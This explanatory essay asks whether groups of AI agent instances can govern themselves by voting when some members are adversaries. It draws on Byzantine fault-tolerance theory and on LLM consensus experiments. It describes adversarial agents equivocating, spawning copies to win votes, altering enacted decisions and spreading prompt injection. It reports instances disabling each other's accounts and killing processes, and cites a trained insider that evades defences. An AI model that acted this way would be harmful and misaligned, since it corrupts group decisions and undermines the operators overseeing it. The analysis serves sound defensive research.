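# Can AI Instances Govern Themselves Democratically When Some of Them Are Adversaries?

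## What would it mean for AI instances to govern themselves, and who counts as an adversary?

AI agents govern themselves democratically when they settle the questions that concern all of them by making proposals, discussing them and voting, without a human operator or a lead agent deciding for them. An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools to work on a task over many steps. Developers already run agents in groups, often as copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that hunted for software vulnerabilities together, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. That group did not govern itself, because a separate arbiter made the final decisions. Some simulated groups do make their own laws. In *Emergence World* (2026), ten agents can amend their town's constitution by a 70% vote.

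Research on voting rules and on computer networks bears on whether such a group can keep making sound decisions while some of its members work against it. Network engineers have studied sabotage by insiders since about 1980.

Suppose ten instances of one model work on parts of the same software project and share a compute budget of 1,000 processor hours a week. Each could use more than a tenth of the hours. Every Monday they vote on how to divide the hours. Any instance may propose a division, and a proposal passes if it gets at least q yes votes, where q is the passing threshold. The group has n members, in this case ten, and f of them are adversaries. Here f can be anything from zero to four, the most that leaves the other members a majority. The members don't know f or which of their colleagues are adversaries.

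### How copies of one model come to differ

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions, memory and context (the text it is currently working from). A member is an instance or agent entitled to speak and vote in the group. Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but they are not necessarily on the same side. Anthropic distinguishes agents by their context and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory) as well as by their model, and both context and scaffolding can vary a great deal between copies.

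Instances differ most obviously in their instructions, which can keep them from being equals with a common purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, describes two such cases. An instance may negotiate for one person against another instance acting for someone else, or it may direct subagents, in a role roughly like an employer's.

Instances also differ in what they remember. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a blog essay on that document, points out that instances have separate contexts and share no memory, and that many live only long enough to finish a subtask, never learning how it fits into the larger plan. In the compute group, instance 3 may have read the log that explains why last week's biggest job crashed. The other nine have not, so they have to rely on its account of what the log contains.

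An attacker can also compromise an instance by planting instructions in a web page or file that the instance will read while working. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a compromise can spread from agent to agent, and that the classical theory of fault tolerance assumes a fixed, known number of bad participants. In the compute group, that number, f, might rise from one on Monday to four by Thursday with no change in the membership list.

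AI instances can become adversaries without being told to attack anyone. Anthropic gave three instances of the same model the job of rewriting one piece of software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The instances could not all succeed, and they mistook one another for saboteurs and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes.

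The number of agents in a group is therefore less obvious than it looks. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They count whatever acts in pursuit of one coherent set of goals as one agent, whether or not it is conscious. (What a member "wants" is best read in the same behavioural sense.) By that test, four adversaries with a common aim are a single agent with four votes, and six faithful copies might also be a single agent. The instance is still the practical unit for voting, because instances cast the ballots, but one vote per instance may be very different from one vote per agent.

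### From admission to enforcement

A decision of the compute group passes through six stages, and an adversary can interfere at each one. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out an unusually detailed design for agents that have different human owners and write their rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain exactly as written. This design is a useful contrast to the much simpler Monday vote.

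Admission determines who is a member. In AgentCity, a registrar ties each agent to a human owner, and each agent posts a stake that it can lose. An adversary's obvious move is to join several times under different names, which is called a Sybil attack. This is easy for software, since an instance with permission to start new processes could start more copies of itself and present them as separate agents.

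At the proposal stage, an adversary can flood the agenda or hide something in a sensible plan. For example, its plan might divide 900 hours well but assign another 100 to a vaguely labelled maintenance job that is really the adversary's own project. AgentCity requires five sponsors for each proposal, which keeps out nuisance motions. In a group of ten, that rule would also make it hard for a faithful member to propose an unpopular idea.

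The instances then hold a discussion, which in Ruan and Zhang's design begins with a briefing on past performance and a straw poll, followed by up to three rounds of argument in random speaking order. An adversary can lie about how long a job will take, tell instances 2 and 5 different things if private messages are possible, or keep talking until the deadline passes.

During a vote, an adversary can misstate its preferences, trade votes with its allies or refuse to take part. AgentCity counts a vote as valid only if at least 60% of the agents take part. With ten instances, that means six, so four adversaries can invalidate a vote by boycotting it if even one other member is absent.

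Enactment turns the approved text into something a machine carries out, and it gets less attention than it deserves. Somebody has to edit the scheduler's configuration file, and an adversary doing that job could change the approved 30 hours to 300 even if the vote was conducted properly. AgentCity guards against this by automatically comparing each figure in the proposal that passed with the contract that goes live.

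The last stage is enforcement, in which machinery outside the members' control makes a decision take effect whether or not they consent. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) distinguishes machinery that makes violations impossible from machinery that detects and punishes them. A scheduler that refuses any job over its allotment prevents violations, while a usage log with penalties punishes them afterward. A group with neither relies on its members to respect the result. An adversary facing a preventive scheduler has to attack the scheduler. Under a penalty system, it can also accuse a faithful member so that the penalty falls on that member.

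None of these designs is fully self-governing. In AgentCity, only humans can change the foundational rules, and the agents that register members and run debates are trusted clerks without a vote. For every such design, we should ask how much of its resilience comes from the voters and how much from parts they cannot change.

### Faithful, self-interested and adversarial members

An adversary of this kind is called "Byzantine", a technical term from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They compared the malfunctioning parts of a computer system to traitors among generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan even though the traitors may send them conflicting reports.

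Later work added a type between loyal and traitorous. The Byzantine–Altruistic–Rational model, as *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) sets it out, has altruistic agents who always follow the protocol, rational agents who depart from it when that raises their payoff, and Byzantine agents who may depart from it in any way at all. The members of the compute group divide along similar lines:

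- A faithful member follows the agreed procedure and wants the group's stated goal, here the finished software. Much of the literature says "honest". The definition asks for more than the model's altruism does, since an instance could obey every rule of procedure and still not care whether the project succeeds.
- A self-interested member follows the procedure only when doing so serves its own aims, such as getting its own component done first.
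- An adversary may do anything, including acting against its own interest, to make the group fail.

The clause about its own interest matters because defences often assume rational participants. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) observes that such defences may not cover those who would spend money for no return except disruption. If overuse carries a fine of 50 hours, a self-interested instance that stood to gain 30 will comply, but an adversary may decide that the disruption is worth the fine. Ruan and Zhang plan to simulate 60% cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial agents, proportions they chose rather than estimated from real deployments.

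A member can do damage without being an adversary. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but produce wrong answers, from adversarial agents, which do not follow it. The paper calls both "Byzantine" because the other agents cannot tell from a message which kind sent it. Grouping them is reasonable for filtering out bad answers in a single round, but it is a poor basis for deciding which members to trust later. A faulty instance that misjudges a running time may correct itself once it sees a better argument, and its errors are not aimed at any particular outcome. An adversary can answer correctly for weeks and then give a wrong answer when its vote is decisive. The term "adversary" therefore covers only members that work to make the group fail, and f does not count members that are merely mistaken.

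Dissenters don't count as adversaries either. Anthropic ran experiments with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that should decide the matter are known only to individual members. Instance 3, with its crash log, is in a similar position. It votes against an apparent consensus, cites evidence that nobody else has seen and keeps pressing the point. An adversary trying to stall the group would do the same. A group that treats persistent dissent as hostility may therefore expel the one member who could have saved it from a mistake, and an adversary would support the expulsion.

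### Four aims that come apart

Calling a scheme "robust" means little unless we specify what it should keep doing under attack. There are at least four possible answers.

One is agreement, which *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies almost in isolation. Its agents must settle on one number between 0 and 50, and no honest agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Three terms from distributed computing apply. Safety means that the group makes no wrong or conflicting decision. Liveness means that it reaches a decision at all. Validity means that the decision comes from what faithful members proposed or want; in that study, the final number must be one that an honest agent held at the start. The three are easy to satisfy separately. If the compute group never decides anything, it is safe. If it gives all 1,000 hours to instance 1 every week by default,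 it is live and free of conflict, but the outcome does not depend on what the faithful members want.

Another aim is to reach a correct answer. Lee and colleagues work only with questions that have a true answer, so agreement is valuable only when the agreed answer is correct. Some of the compute group's questions are also factual, such as whether a job will finish by Friday on 200 hours. Ten instances can all agree on the answer and be wrong. The group can also fail to pass anything even when most members have the right estimate.

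Whether to spend the spare hours on testing or on new features is a matter of preference, so the aim is to combine preferences fairly. *Voting-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from the Australian research agency CSIRO, treats fairness, accountability and better answers as separate benefits of a vote. It allows equal votes or votes weighted by role, and warns that some agents may gain most of the decision rights. Weighting votes can bring one benefit at the expense of another. Extra weight for a good forecasting record might improve the group's estimates, but it would also give more influence to an adversary patient enough to build up a good record first. Equal votes don't guarantee fairness either, since a majority of instances could vote themselves the whole budget even if the count were accurate and the group had no adversaries.

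Finally, somebody may want the result obeyed. A scheduler that cannot be bypassed achieves this, but it carries out a corrupted decision as reliably as a sound one. Strong enforcement also makes capturing the vote more valuable, which can make weaknesses in the earlier steps more dangerous.

### The five conditions of baseline cooperation

Any voting scheme assumes some cooperation before the first ballot. "Cooperation" is too vague to test, so it helps to split this baseline into five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

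**Enough faithful and competent members.** Good intentions do not make up for bad estimates. With four adversaries, the compute group has at most six faithful members. If two of those six misread a forecast, only four members are both faithful and right, which is no more than the number of adversaries.

Voting protects a group only if its members do not all fail together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that nominally distinct agents may share underlying models and systematic errors. Suppose an attacker finds a sentence that makes this model act against the group, and plants it in the project's shared documentation. All ten instances read it, and f, the number of faulty instances, goes from zero to ten in an afternoon. Ruan and Zhang include a compromised model provider among their classes of adversary and look to a mix of models for protection, which copies of one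 model do not have.

One condition is **fixed membership, with one vote each**. If one of the four adversaries starts five copies of itself and gets them onto the roll, the group grows to fifteen members, nine of them adversaries. The adversaries then have a majority without having persuaded anybody. Ghoroghi studies open systems, where members come and go and no common objective can be assumed, so this condition is missing from the outset.

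**Votes and messages must be delivered and counted as cast.** An instance that collects the ballots can report seven yes votes when there were five. In CSIRO's pattern, for example, the agent whose draft is under discussion also coordinates the vote on how to revise it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares a central host, which may belong to one of the parties and may cheat, with a shared record of signed entries that every party can check for itself. Such a record can show who voted and how, but not whether they voted wisely.

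Self-government depends on members complying with the group's decisions. Suppose the group allots 50 hours of compute to instance 9, which has the passwords to the machines and uses 200. Imperial College London's summary of the book *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems* describes self-organisation in human societies as critically dependent on voluntary compliance with rules that the members have agreed among themselves and can change. A resolution that all resolutions are binding would affect only the members who were going to comply anyway. A scheduler that cuts instance 9 off at 50 hours would work better, but someone must control the scheduler, and if that someone is a member, the group still depends on that member's compliance.

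## How many adversaries can a group tolerate and still agree?

Suppose the compute group has nobody to collect its ballots, so each instance sends its vote to the other nine and does its own count. A proposal needs six yes votes. Five faithful members vote yes and four vote no. Instance 7, the only adversary, tells instance 2 that it votes yes and tells instance 5 that it votes no. Instance 2 counts six yes votes and starts using the new division of hours, while instance 5 counts five and keeps the old one. Both counted correctly, but they had received different votes from instance 7. The faithful members therefore need to agree on what each instance voted before they count.

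*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) describes how this problem arose in the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. The designers at first assumed that the processors could settle the time or a sensor reading by simple majority vote. Tolerating one faulty processor takes four processors in total, although Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people generally believed three were enough. With ordinary messages, n members can be sure of agreeing despite f adversaries only if n is at least 3f + 1, so adversaries must make up less than a third of the group. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three adversaries, but with four, no protocol is certain to work, even though the other six members are faithful.

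Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender passing on a single value. This problem, now called Byzantine agreement, has two requirements. All faithful receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is faithful, that value must be the one it sent. A group that can do this once can repeat it for each of ten ballots. Every faithful member then holds the same list of ten votes, so any fixed counting rule gives them all the same result, even if they don't know who the adversary is.

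### One liar among three

In a group of three members, A, B and C, A has to send the others a yes or a no. B and C can discuss what they received for as long as they like. Each can tell who sent any message it gets, but neither can prove to the other what A told it. There are three situations to consider.

1. A is faithful and sends yes to both. C is the adversary and tells B that A said no. Since A is faithful, B has to settle on yes.
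2. A is faithful and sends no to both. B is the adversary and tells C that A said yes. C has to settle on no.
3. A is the adversary. It sends yes to B and no to C, and both report truthfully what they heard.

In the third situation, B has a yes from A and a report from C that A said no. B had the same information in the first situation, so it settles on yes. C settles on no because it has the same information as in the second situation. B and C therefore disagree, even though both are faithful.

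A cleverer rule for B doesn't help, because any rule must give the same answer when the messages are the same. If B trusted C over A, for example, it would go wrong in the first situation. More discussion doesn't help either, because a lying C in the first situation can give B the same replies that a truthful C would give in the third. Lamport and colleagues told readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof in the 1980 paper, showing that the impossibility holds even with infinitely many rounds of messages.

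The result for larger groups follows from the fact that three members cannot withstand one adversary. If a protocol let nine members withstand three adversaries, three members could run it by each playing three of the nine parts. One adversary among them would control only three parts, so the protocol would still succeed, and the three members would have withstood one adversary. Since that is impossible, no such protocol exists for nine. The argument does not work for ten members, because one of the three players would have to take four parts, and an adversary in that position would control more parts than the protocol is designed to withstand.

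The same bound holds for weaker forms of agreement. Lamport and colleagues found that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal. Lamport's *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (1983) finds the same limit for another weaker version, which covers databases that must all save a transaction or all discard it.

A fourth member makes agreement possible. Member A sends its value to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each then takes the majority of its three values, or a default such as "no" if there is no majority. If D is the adversary and A sent "yes", B has "yes" from both A and C, plus whatever D reported, so B settles on "yes", and C does the same. If A is the adversary, B, C and D are all faithful and end up with the same three values, so they reach the same result whatever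 A sent.

With more adversaries, the members also have to relay reports of reports ("B told me that C told it that A said yes"), which takes many more messages. For ten members and three adversaries, the method of Lamport and colleagues can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to settle a single ballot, or about 30,000 for all ten. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found methods in which the number of messages grows much more slowly with the number of adversaries. They also proved that the worst case requires at least f + 1 rounds, whatever kind of messages the members exchange.

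### What signatures change

In the three-member proof, B always knows which messages came from C. Engineers call a connection that identifies the sender in this way an authenticated channel, and the one-third bound applies even with such channels. But B cannot prove to C what A said. B could do so if A attached a digital signature to its messages, which is data that only the sender could have produced and that anyone can verify.

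The literature uses "authenticated" both for channels that reliably identify the sender and for messages that carry signatures. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the one-third bound for authenticated channels, while Dolev and Strong use "authentication" to mean signatures, and the bound doesn't apply to their result. Both are right, but a developer who relies on Dolev and Strong's result when instances can only verify who is messaging them will overestimate how many adversaries the group can tolerate.

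With signatures, C can no longer invent a "no" from A, because it cannot sign as A. If A signs both a "yes" and a "no", B and C can compare them, see that A has contradicted itself, and both fall back on the default.

The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains a remaining loophole. Suppose the members allow two rounds of messages. A sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed yes to B alone at the last moment of the second. B settles on yes but has no time to pass the message on, so C receives nothing and settles on the default.

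Dolev and Strong closed this loophole by requiring more signatures the later a message arrives. In round 1, a member accepts a value only if the original sender has signed it. In round 2 the value must carry two different signatures, in round 3 three, and so on. A member that accepts a value adds its own signature and sends the result to everybody. With f adversaries, the protocol stops after f + 1 rounds, so four adversaries require five rounds. A value that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one belongs to a faithful member, which will already have sent the value to everyone. So if one faithful member has accepted a value, all of them have. Each member then adopts the value it has accepted if there is exactly one, and otherwise uses the default. A member needs to pass on only the first two values it accepts, since two are enough to expose the sender.

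The method lets faithful members agree on how everyone voted, no matter how many adversaries there are. It does not ensure that the group's decision reflects what the faithful members want. If eight of the ten instances were adversaries, the remaining two would still agree about how all ten had voted, but they would lose every vote.

Suppose that when all the faithful members want the same thing, the group must choose it. Now suppose all ten instances follow the protocol, but five vote yes and five vote no. The yes half can't rule out that the other five are adversaries pretending to want no, so it has to settle on yes. For the same reason, the no half has to settle on no, and the group fails to agree. Signatures don't help, because an adversary can validly sign its own false ballot. The faithful members therefore need a majority, so n must be at least 2f + 1. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement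 with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* describes that ratio as optimal for groups with signatures and reliable timing. Under those conditions, the compute group could tolerate four adversaries instead of three.

An instance can sign messages only if it has a secret that the others can't read, and ten copies running under one user account may not have such secrets. Lamport and colleagues add that members should number their messages. Otherwise an adversary could present instance 2's signed yes from last Monday as its vote on this Monday's proposal.

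Even with signatures, a member that knows it received a message in round 3 cannot prove to others later when it arrived, as Decentralized Thoughts points out. If half or more of the members are adversaries, an instance that starts on Tuesday and reads Monday's records may therefore be unable to tell which decision the faithful members reached.

### When messages can be late

All these protocols proceed in rounds, so a member must be able to conclude that a missing message is not coming. Lamport and colleagues note that this requires roughly synchronized clocks and a known limit on delays. AI instances may have neither. An instance running a long test might not reply for an hour, and until it does, the others can't tell whether it has crashed.

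Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if there is no limit on delays, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a decision when even one member might crash. This is true even when no member lies and every message to a working member eventually arrives intact.

Their proof begins with the members' initial votes. Some sets of votes lead to a yes and others to a no. If we turn a yes set into a no set by changing one vote at a time, at some step a single member's vote must change the outcome. If that member crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell which way it would have voted, so they must reach the same decision in both cases. In at least one of the two cases, then, the outcome also depends on which messages are slow. Fischer and colleagues then show that whenever the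 outcome is still open, any waiting message can be delivered at some point without settling it. Repeating this step forever produces a run in which every message arrives but the group never decides.

Only the guarantee of liveness fails here. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not mean such problems are unsolvable in practice. A group can avoid this failure by letting members make random choices, so that no unlucky pattern of delays can keep matching them forever. Rabin's *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (1983) gives such a method, which works without timing guarantees and takes a small average number of rounds, however large the group is.

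Another way out is to assume a little more about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied systems in which delays have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only from some unknown moment on. This seems a fair description of instances that usually answer within minutes and occasionally don't. For a group of ten, the minimum group sizes that Dwork and colleagues list work out to these maximum numbers of failures, for deterministic protocols:

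| Message delays | Crashes only | Adversaries, with signatures | Adversaries, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | any number | any number (four, if the decision must reflect faithful members' votes) | 3 |
| Unknown limit, or one that holds only eventually | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures stop helping in the middle row because a member can't afford to wait for everybody. If up to f members may never answer, it has to act on n − f replies. With ten members and three adversaries, that means seven replies. Any two sets of seven overlap in at least four members, so at least one faithful member is in both and can keep the two decisions consistent. With four adversaries, each member has to act on six replies. Two sets of six may have only two members in common, and both of those could be adversaries who sign one thing for the first set and the opposite for the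 second. (The same overlap argument matters when a group chooses its passing threshold.)

### Who can talk to whom

So far every member has been able to message every other directly. In many groups of agents they can't, for instance because all messages go through a lead agent. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proved that without signatures, such a group can reach agreement only if the adversaries make up less than a third of the members and number less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut some of the others off from each other. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) shows that the conditions are the same when members don't know the layout of the network.

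The second condition ensures that true messages can outnumber false ones. Suppose instance 1 can reach instance 10 only through six others, three of which are adversaries. Instance 10 may then get three messages that say yes and three that say no, with no way to choose between them. A seventh route, through an honest instance, would give the true message a majority. For ten instances to tolerate three adversaries, each must have direct links to at least seven others. If the ten instances form a ring, in which each talks only to its two neighbours, the connectivity is two and they can't tolerate a single adversary. The same is true if every message passes through one coordinator.

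Signatures help a great deal because a relay can withhold a signed message but cannot alter it. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with signatures and messages that arrive on time, the faithful members can agree if they can reach one another through other faithful members. A ring of ten with one adversary meets this condition because the other nine still form an unbroken line.

### Settling for close answers

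Some decisions don't need exact agreement. If the instances are estimating how many hours a test run will take, it may be enough for their estimates to end up within an hour of each other. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) give a simple method for this in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. In each round, every member sends its current estimate to everyone. Each member then takes the estimates it has received and its own, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages some of the rest. With ten members and three adversaries, four estimates remain, and the new estimate is halfway between the lowest and the highest of these.

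Suppose the seven faithful members start with estimates of 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 34 and 40 hours. The three adversaries all send 0 to instance 2 and 100 to instance 5.

| | Numbers received, in order | Numbers kept | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 2 | 0, 0, 0, 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 34, 40 | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 23 |
| Instance 5 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 34, 40, 100, 100, 100 | 26, 30, 34, 40 | 33 |

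With plain averages, instance 2 would have arrived at 19.6 and instance 5 at 49.6, both outside the range of the faithful estimates. Trimming the three highest and three lowest numbers prevents this. At most three numbers come from adversaries, so every remaining number lies between two faithful estimates.

The faithful members' estimates were 20 hours apart at the start and are now at most 10 apart. Dolev and colleagues prove that for these values of n and f the gap at least halves in every round, whatever the adversaries send, so five rounds are enough to bring it under an hour. But the members can't see which estimates are faithful, so each decides how many rounds to run from the range of all the numbers it received in the first round. Instance 5 saw a range of 80 hours and would plan for seven rounds. The group still finishes, but the adversaries can make it run more rounds than it needs.

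The adversaries can also influence the answer. If all three send 100 to everybody, every faithful member moves to 33 at once. If they send 0, the faithful members move to 23. Either result meets the definition of success, since it lies within the range of the faithful members' estimates. But if 33 hours is over budget and 23 is not, the adversaries have in effect made the decision.

Approximate agreement is subject to the same one-third bound as exact agreement when timing is reliable. It is most useful when timing is unreliable, because exact agreement then can't be guaranteed. Dolev and colleagues show that members can still bring their values as close together as they like if n is at least 5f + 1, so a group of ten could tolerate one adversary. The method can also tolerate different members being faulty at different times, as long as no more than f are faulty at once. That would suit a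 group in which an attacker can compromise members and the operators can repair them.

In an incomplete network, where each member trims only the numbers it hears from its neighbours, two camps can form that never converge, because each keeps discarding the other's numbers as extreme. Anand and Pappas restate the exact condition that rules this out. For any set of up to f possible adversaries, and any two separate camps among the remaining members, at least one camp must have a member who hears from at least f + 1 of the remaining members outside that camp. That member can then never discard all of their numbers as too high, or all of them as too low.

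Trimming works only on answers that can be put in order, such as hours or prices. There is no highest or lowest among ten plans for rewriting a piece of software.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

All these protocols require somebody to choose f in advance, and the mathematics doesn't help them find out how many adversaries there are. If f is too low, the guarantee can fail abruptly. Suppose the instance that estimated 40 hours becomes a fourth adversary, while the others still trim three numbers from each end. If all four adversaries send 100, trimming leaves 26, 30, 34 and 100, and the new estimate is 63 hours, nearly double the highest estimate from a faithful instance. A cautious group could set f higher, but a group of ten can't set it above three without breaking the one-third rule.

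The bounds also describe the worst case. A group with more adversaries than they allow may still agree if the adversaries are clumsy or lack an ability that the proof assumes. The three-member proof depends on A telling B one thing and C another. The adversaries that Berdoz and colleagues simulated could not do this, because every member received the same messages. A shared forum would similarly limit adversaries in the compute group if it showed everyone the same posts. A faithful majority would then be enough, but the instances would have to trust whoever ran the forum.

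Reaching agreement does not guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not bring about a bad plan, but they did not try to define "bad". They argued that under majority voting a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither option could then be called bad. This argument is less reassuring for a group near the one-third limit. If seven faithful instances split five to two, three adversaries can still produce a tie. And if the faithful instances split almost evenly only because instance 3 alone has read the crash log, one of the two options could be a serious mistake.

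Finally, these proofs apply only if faithful members follow the protocol exactly. They must relay every message word for word, count signatures and reject anything that comes a round late. Ordinary software does this easily, but a language model asked to pass on nine messages may summarise them instead, and then the proof no longer applies. Developers could avoid this by having a conventional program relay the messages and count the signatures, and asking the model only for its vote. The proofs also do not cover self-interested members.

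The theorems offer much less if the instances are only told to reach agreement. Pease and colleagues presented their algorithms to show that a solution exists, and Anand and Pappas stress that the one-third theorem does not show that any particular way of updating one's position will succeed. For ten instances, three of them adversaries, a protocol exists that cannot fail, but the theorem does not make the instances likely to find it. In experiments, groups of language-model agents often fail to agree even when the share of adversaries is well below one-third.

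## Do language-model agents reach the agreement that theory allows?

Ten ordinary programs with no adversary among them can agree on a number in one exchange if each posts a number and all adopt the lowest. Language-model agents that have to reach agreement by talking find this much harder. Berdoz and colleagues ran their number game 600 times without adversaries, and only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid agreement.

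In each round of the game, every agent posts a number with a short public justification, reads what the others posted, and votes to stop or to continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds if they never do. A run succeeds only if the game stops while all the faithful agents hold the same number, and at least one of them started with that number.

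The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Agents using the 14-billion-weight version succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those using the 8-billion-weight version in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Pairs seem to agree more easily. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over goals without negotiating, and most of the conflicts involved only two agents. With five of the seven small models, the agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of these conflicts.

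Warning agents about possible adversaries made groups succeed less often, even when there were no adversaries. In tests by Berdoz and colleagues, the larger model succeeded in 59.1% of its runs with the warning, while without it the model succeeded in 75.4% and needed about half as many rounds. A faithful agent that expects sabotage may distrust another agent that is just slow to change its position, and hold back its own vote to stop. Members of the compute group don't know whether any of them are adversaries, so whoever writes their instructions has to choose between leaving them unsuspecting and slowing them down with a warning.

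### How much of the deadlock comes from the stopping rule?

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight faithful agents running on the larger model. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. When groups failed, they mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a corrupted number.

The rule for ending the game makes this kind of deadlock easier to cause. It requires votes from two-thirds of all the agents, and the adversaries count toward that total. If they never vote to stop, almost all the faithful agents have to do so in the same round:

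| Adversaries | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Faithful agents who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four adversaries, one hesitant faithful agent can keep the game going even if all eight faithful agents already hold the same number. If that lasts until the deadline, the run counts as a failure, the same as a run in which the eight never came close to agreeing. In the compute group, this rule would require seven votes and there are only six faithful members, so the four adversaries could block it forever.

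The wording of the instructions probably made hesitation more likely. The honest agents' instructions said in one line that all agents had to propose the same value to win, and in another that only the honest agents had to match. An agent that follows the first line will never vote to stop while an adversary holds a different number, and one that follows the second has to guess which other agent is the adversary.

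But the stopping rule can't explain all the failures. Success dropped even with one adversary, when six faithful agents could end the game without the other two. Most runs without adversaries also failed, though no agent was trying to block the vote. A looser rule would carry its own risk, because adversaries could vote to stop while the faithful agents still disagree. If seven of twelve votes were enough, four adversaries would need only three faithful agents to vote with them.

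The adversaries' instructions also help explain why they caused deadlock rather than corruption. Berdoz and colleagues told the adversaries to keep the faithful agents from agreeing and advised them that voting to continue was usually best, but gave them no number of their own to promote. An adversary in the compute group might have the goal of securing a particular division of the hours, in which case a successful vote for that division would serve it.

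The game's definition of success is also stricter than anything the theorems guarantee, because the faithful agents must agree on a number that one of them started with. Suppose nine agents, one of them an adversary, post nine different numbers. Whichever number the group picks, the adversary may have posted it, and the messages would not reveal this. A protocol can guarantee that the faithful agents end up with the same number, but not that one of them started with it. This matters little in these experiments, because invalid results were rare.

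### Trimming the numbers before the model sees them

Anand and Pappas removed the stopping vote. Their groups played a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if all the faithful agents held the same number at the end. The fifteen faithful agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and saw only the numbers from the previous round, without justifications.

A group with fifteen faithful members stays within the one-third rule as long as it has no more than seven adversaries, but these groups began to fail well before that. With six adversaries, none of ten trials succeeded, whether the games lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These games had no stopping vote, so blocking one could not have caused the failures.

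Anand and Pappas then had a program apply the trimming step from approximate agreement before each round, so the model received only the remaining numbers. The success rate rose to about 100%.

The filter doesn't have to be set to the exact number of adversaries. When it was set for six, groups with zero, two and four adversaries each succeeded in all ten trials. Without it, they succeeded in six, three and two out of ten, respectively. Surprisingly, the filter helped even when there were no adversaries and it was discarding twelve good numbers. This is probably because every agent receives the same numbers, so after trimming they all see the same few from the middle and have little left to disagree about.

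These adversaries were easy to filter out because Anand and Pappas gave each one a target near the top or bottom of the range and did not tell them about the filter. Trimming removes numbers at those extremes, which explains why it kept working with more than seven adversaries, where the theory offers no guarantee. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary who stays inside the range of the faithful numbers could evade the filter. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider that remained effective against existing defences.

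The filter also controls only which numbers a model reads. In the classical method, members then average those numbers, but language models don't reliably do so. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight small models how likely various claims were to be true, showed them another agent's estimate, and measured how far their own estimates moved. In 73,080 exchanges, the models sometimes moved past the other agent's estimate and sometimes moved away from it.

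The gap between the most extreme opinions can't grow if members only average one another's opinions, but it can if they move outside the range of those opinions, and small shifts in one direction can then add up. Dhayalkar used the measured behaviour to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the population became confident of false claims without any adversary pushing it, and which agents could talk to each other made almost no difference.

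This makes consensus harder to predict from a map of which agents communicate with each other. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) assume that members average one another's answers, and derive conditions under which a group is sure to agree before its computing budget runs out. Their live trials on a software-planning task showed the predicted trade-off between how fast a group reaches consensus and how much computing it uses, so the assumption may be good enough for some models and tasks. When the answers are numbers, developers could also enforce it by having a program reject any answer outside the range that the filter passed on.

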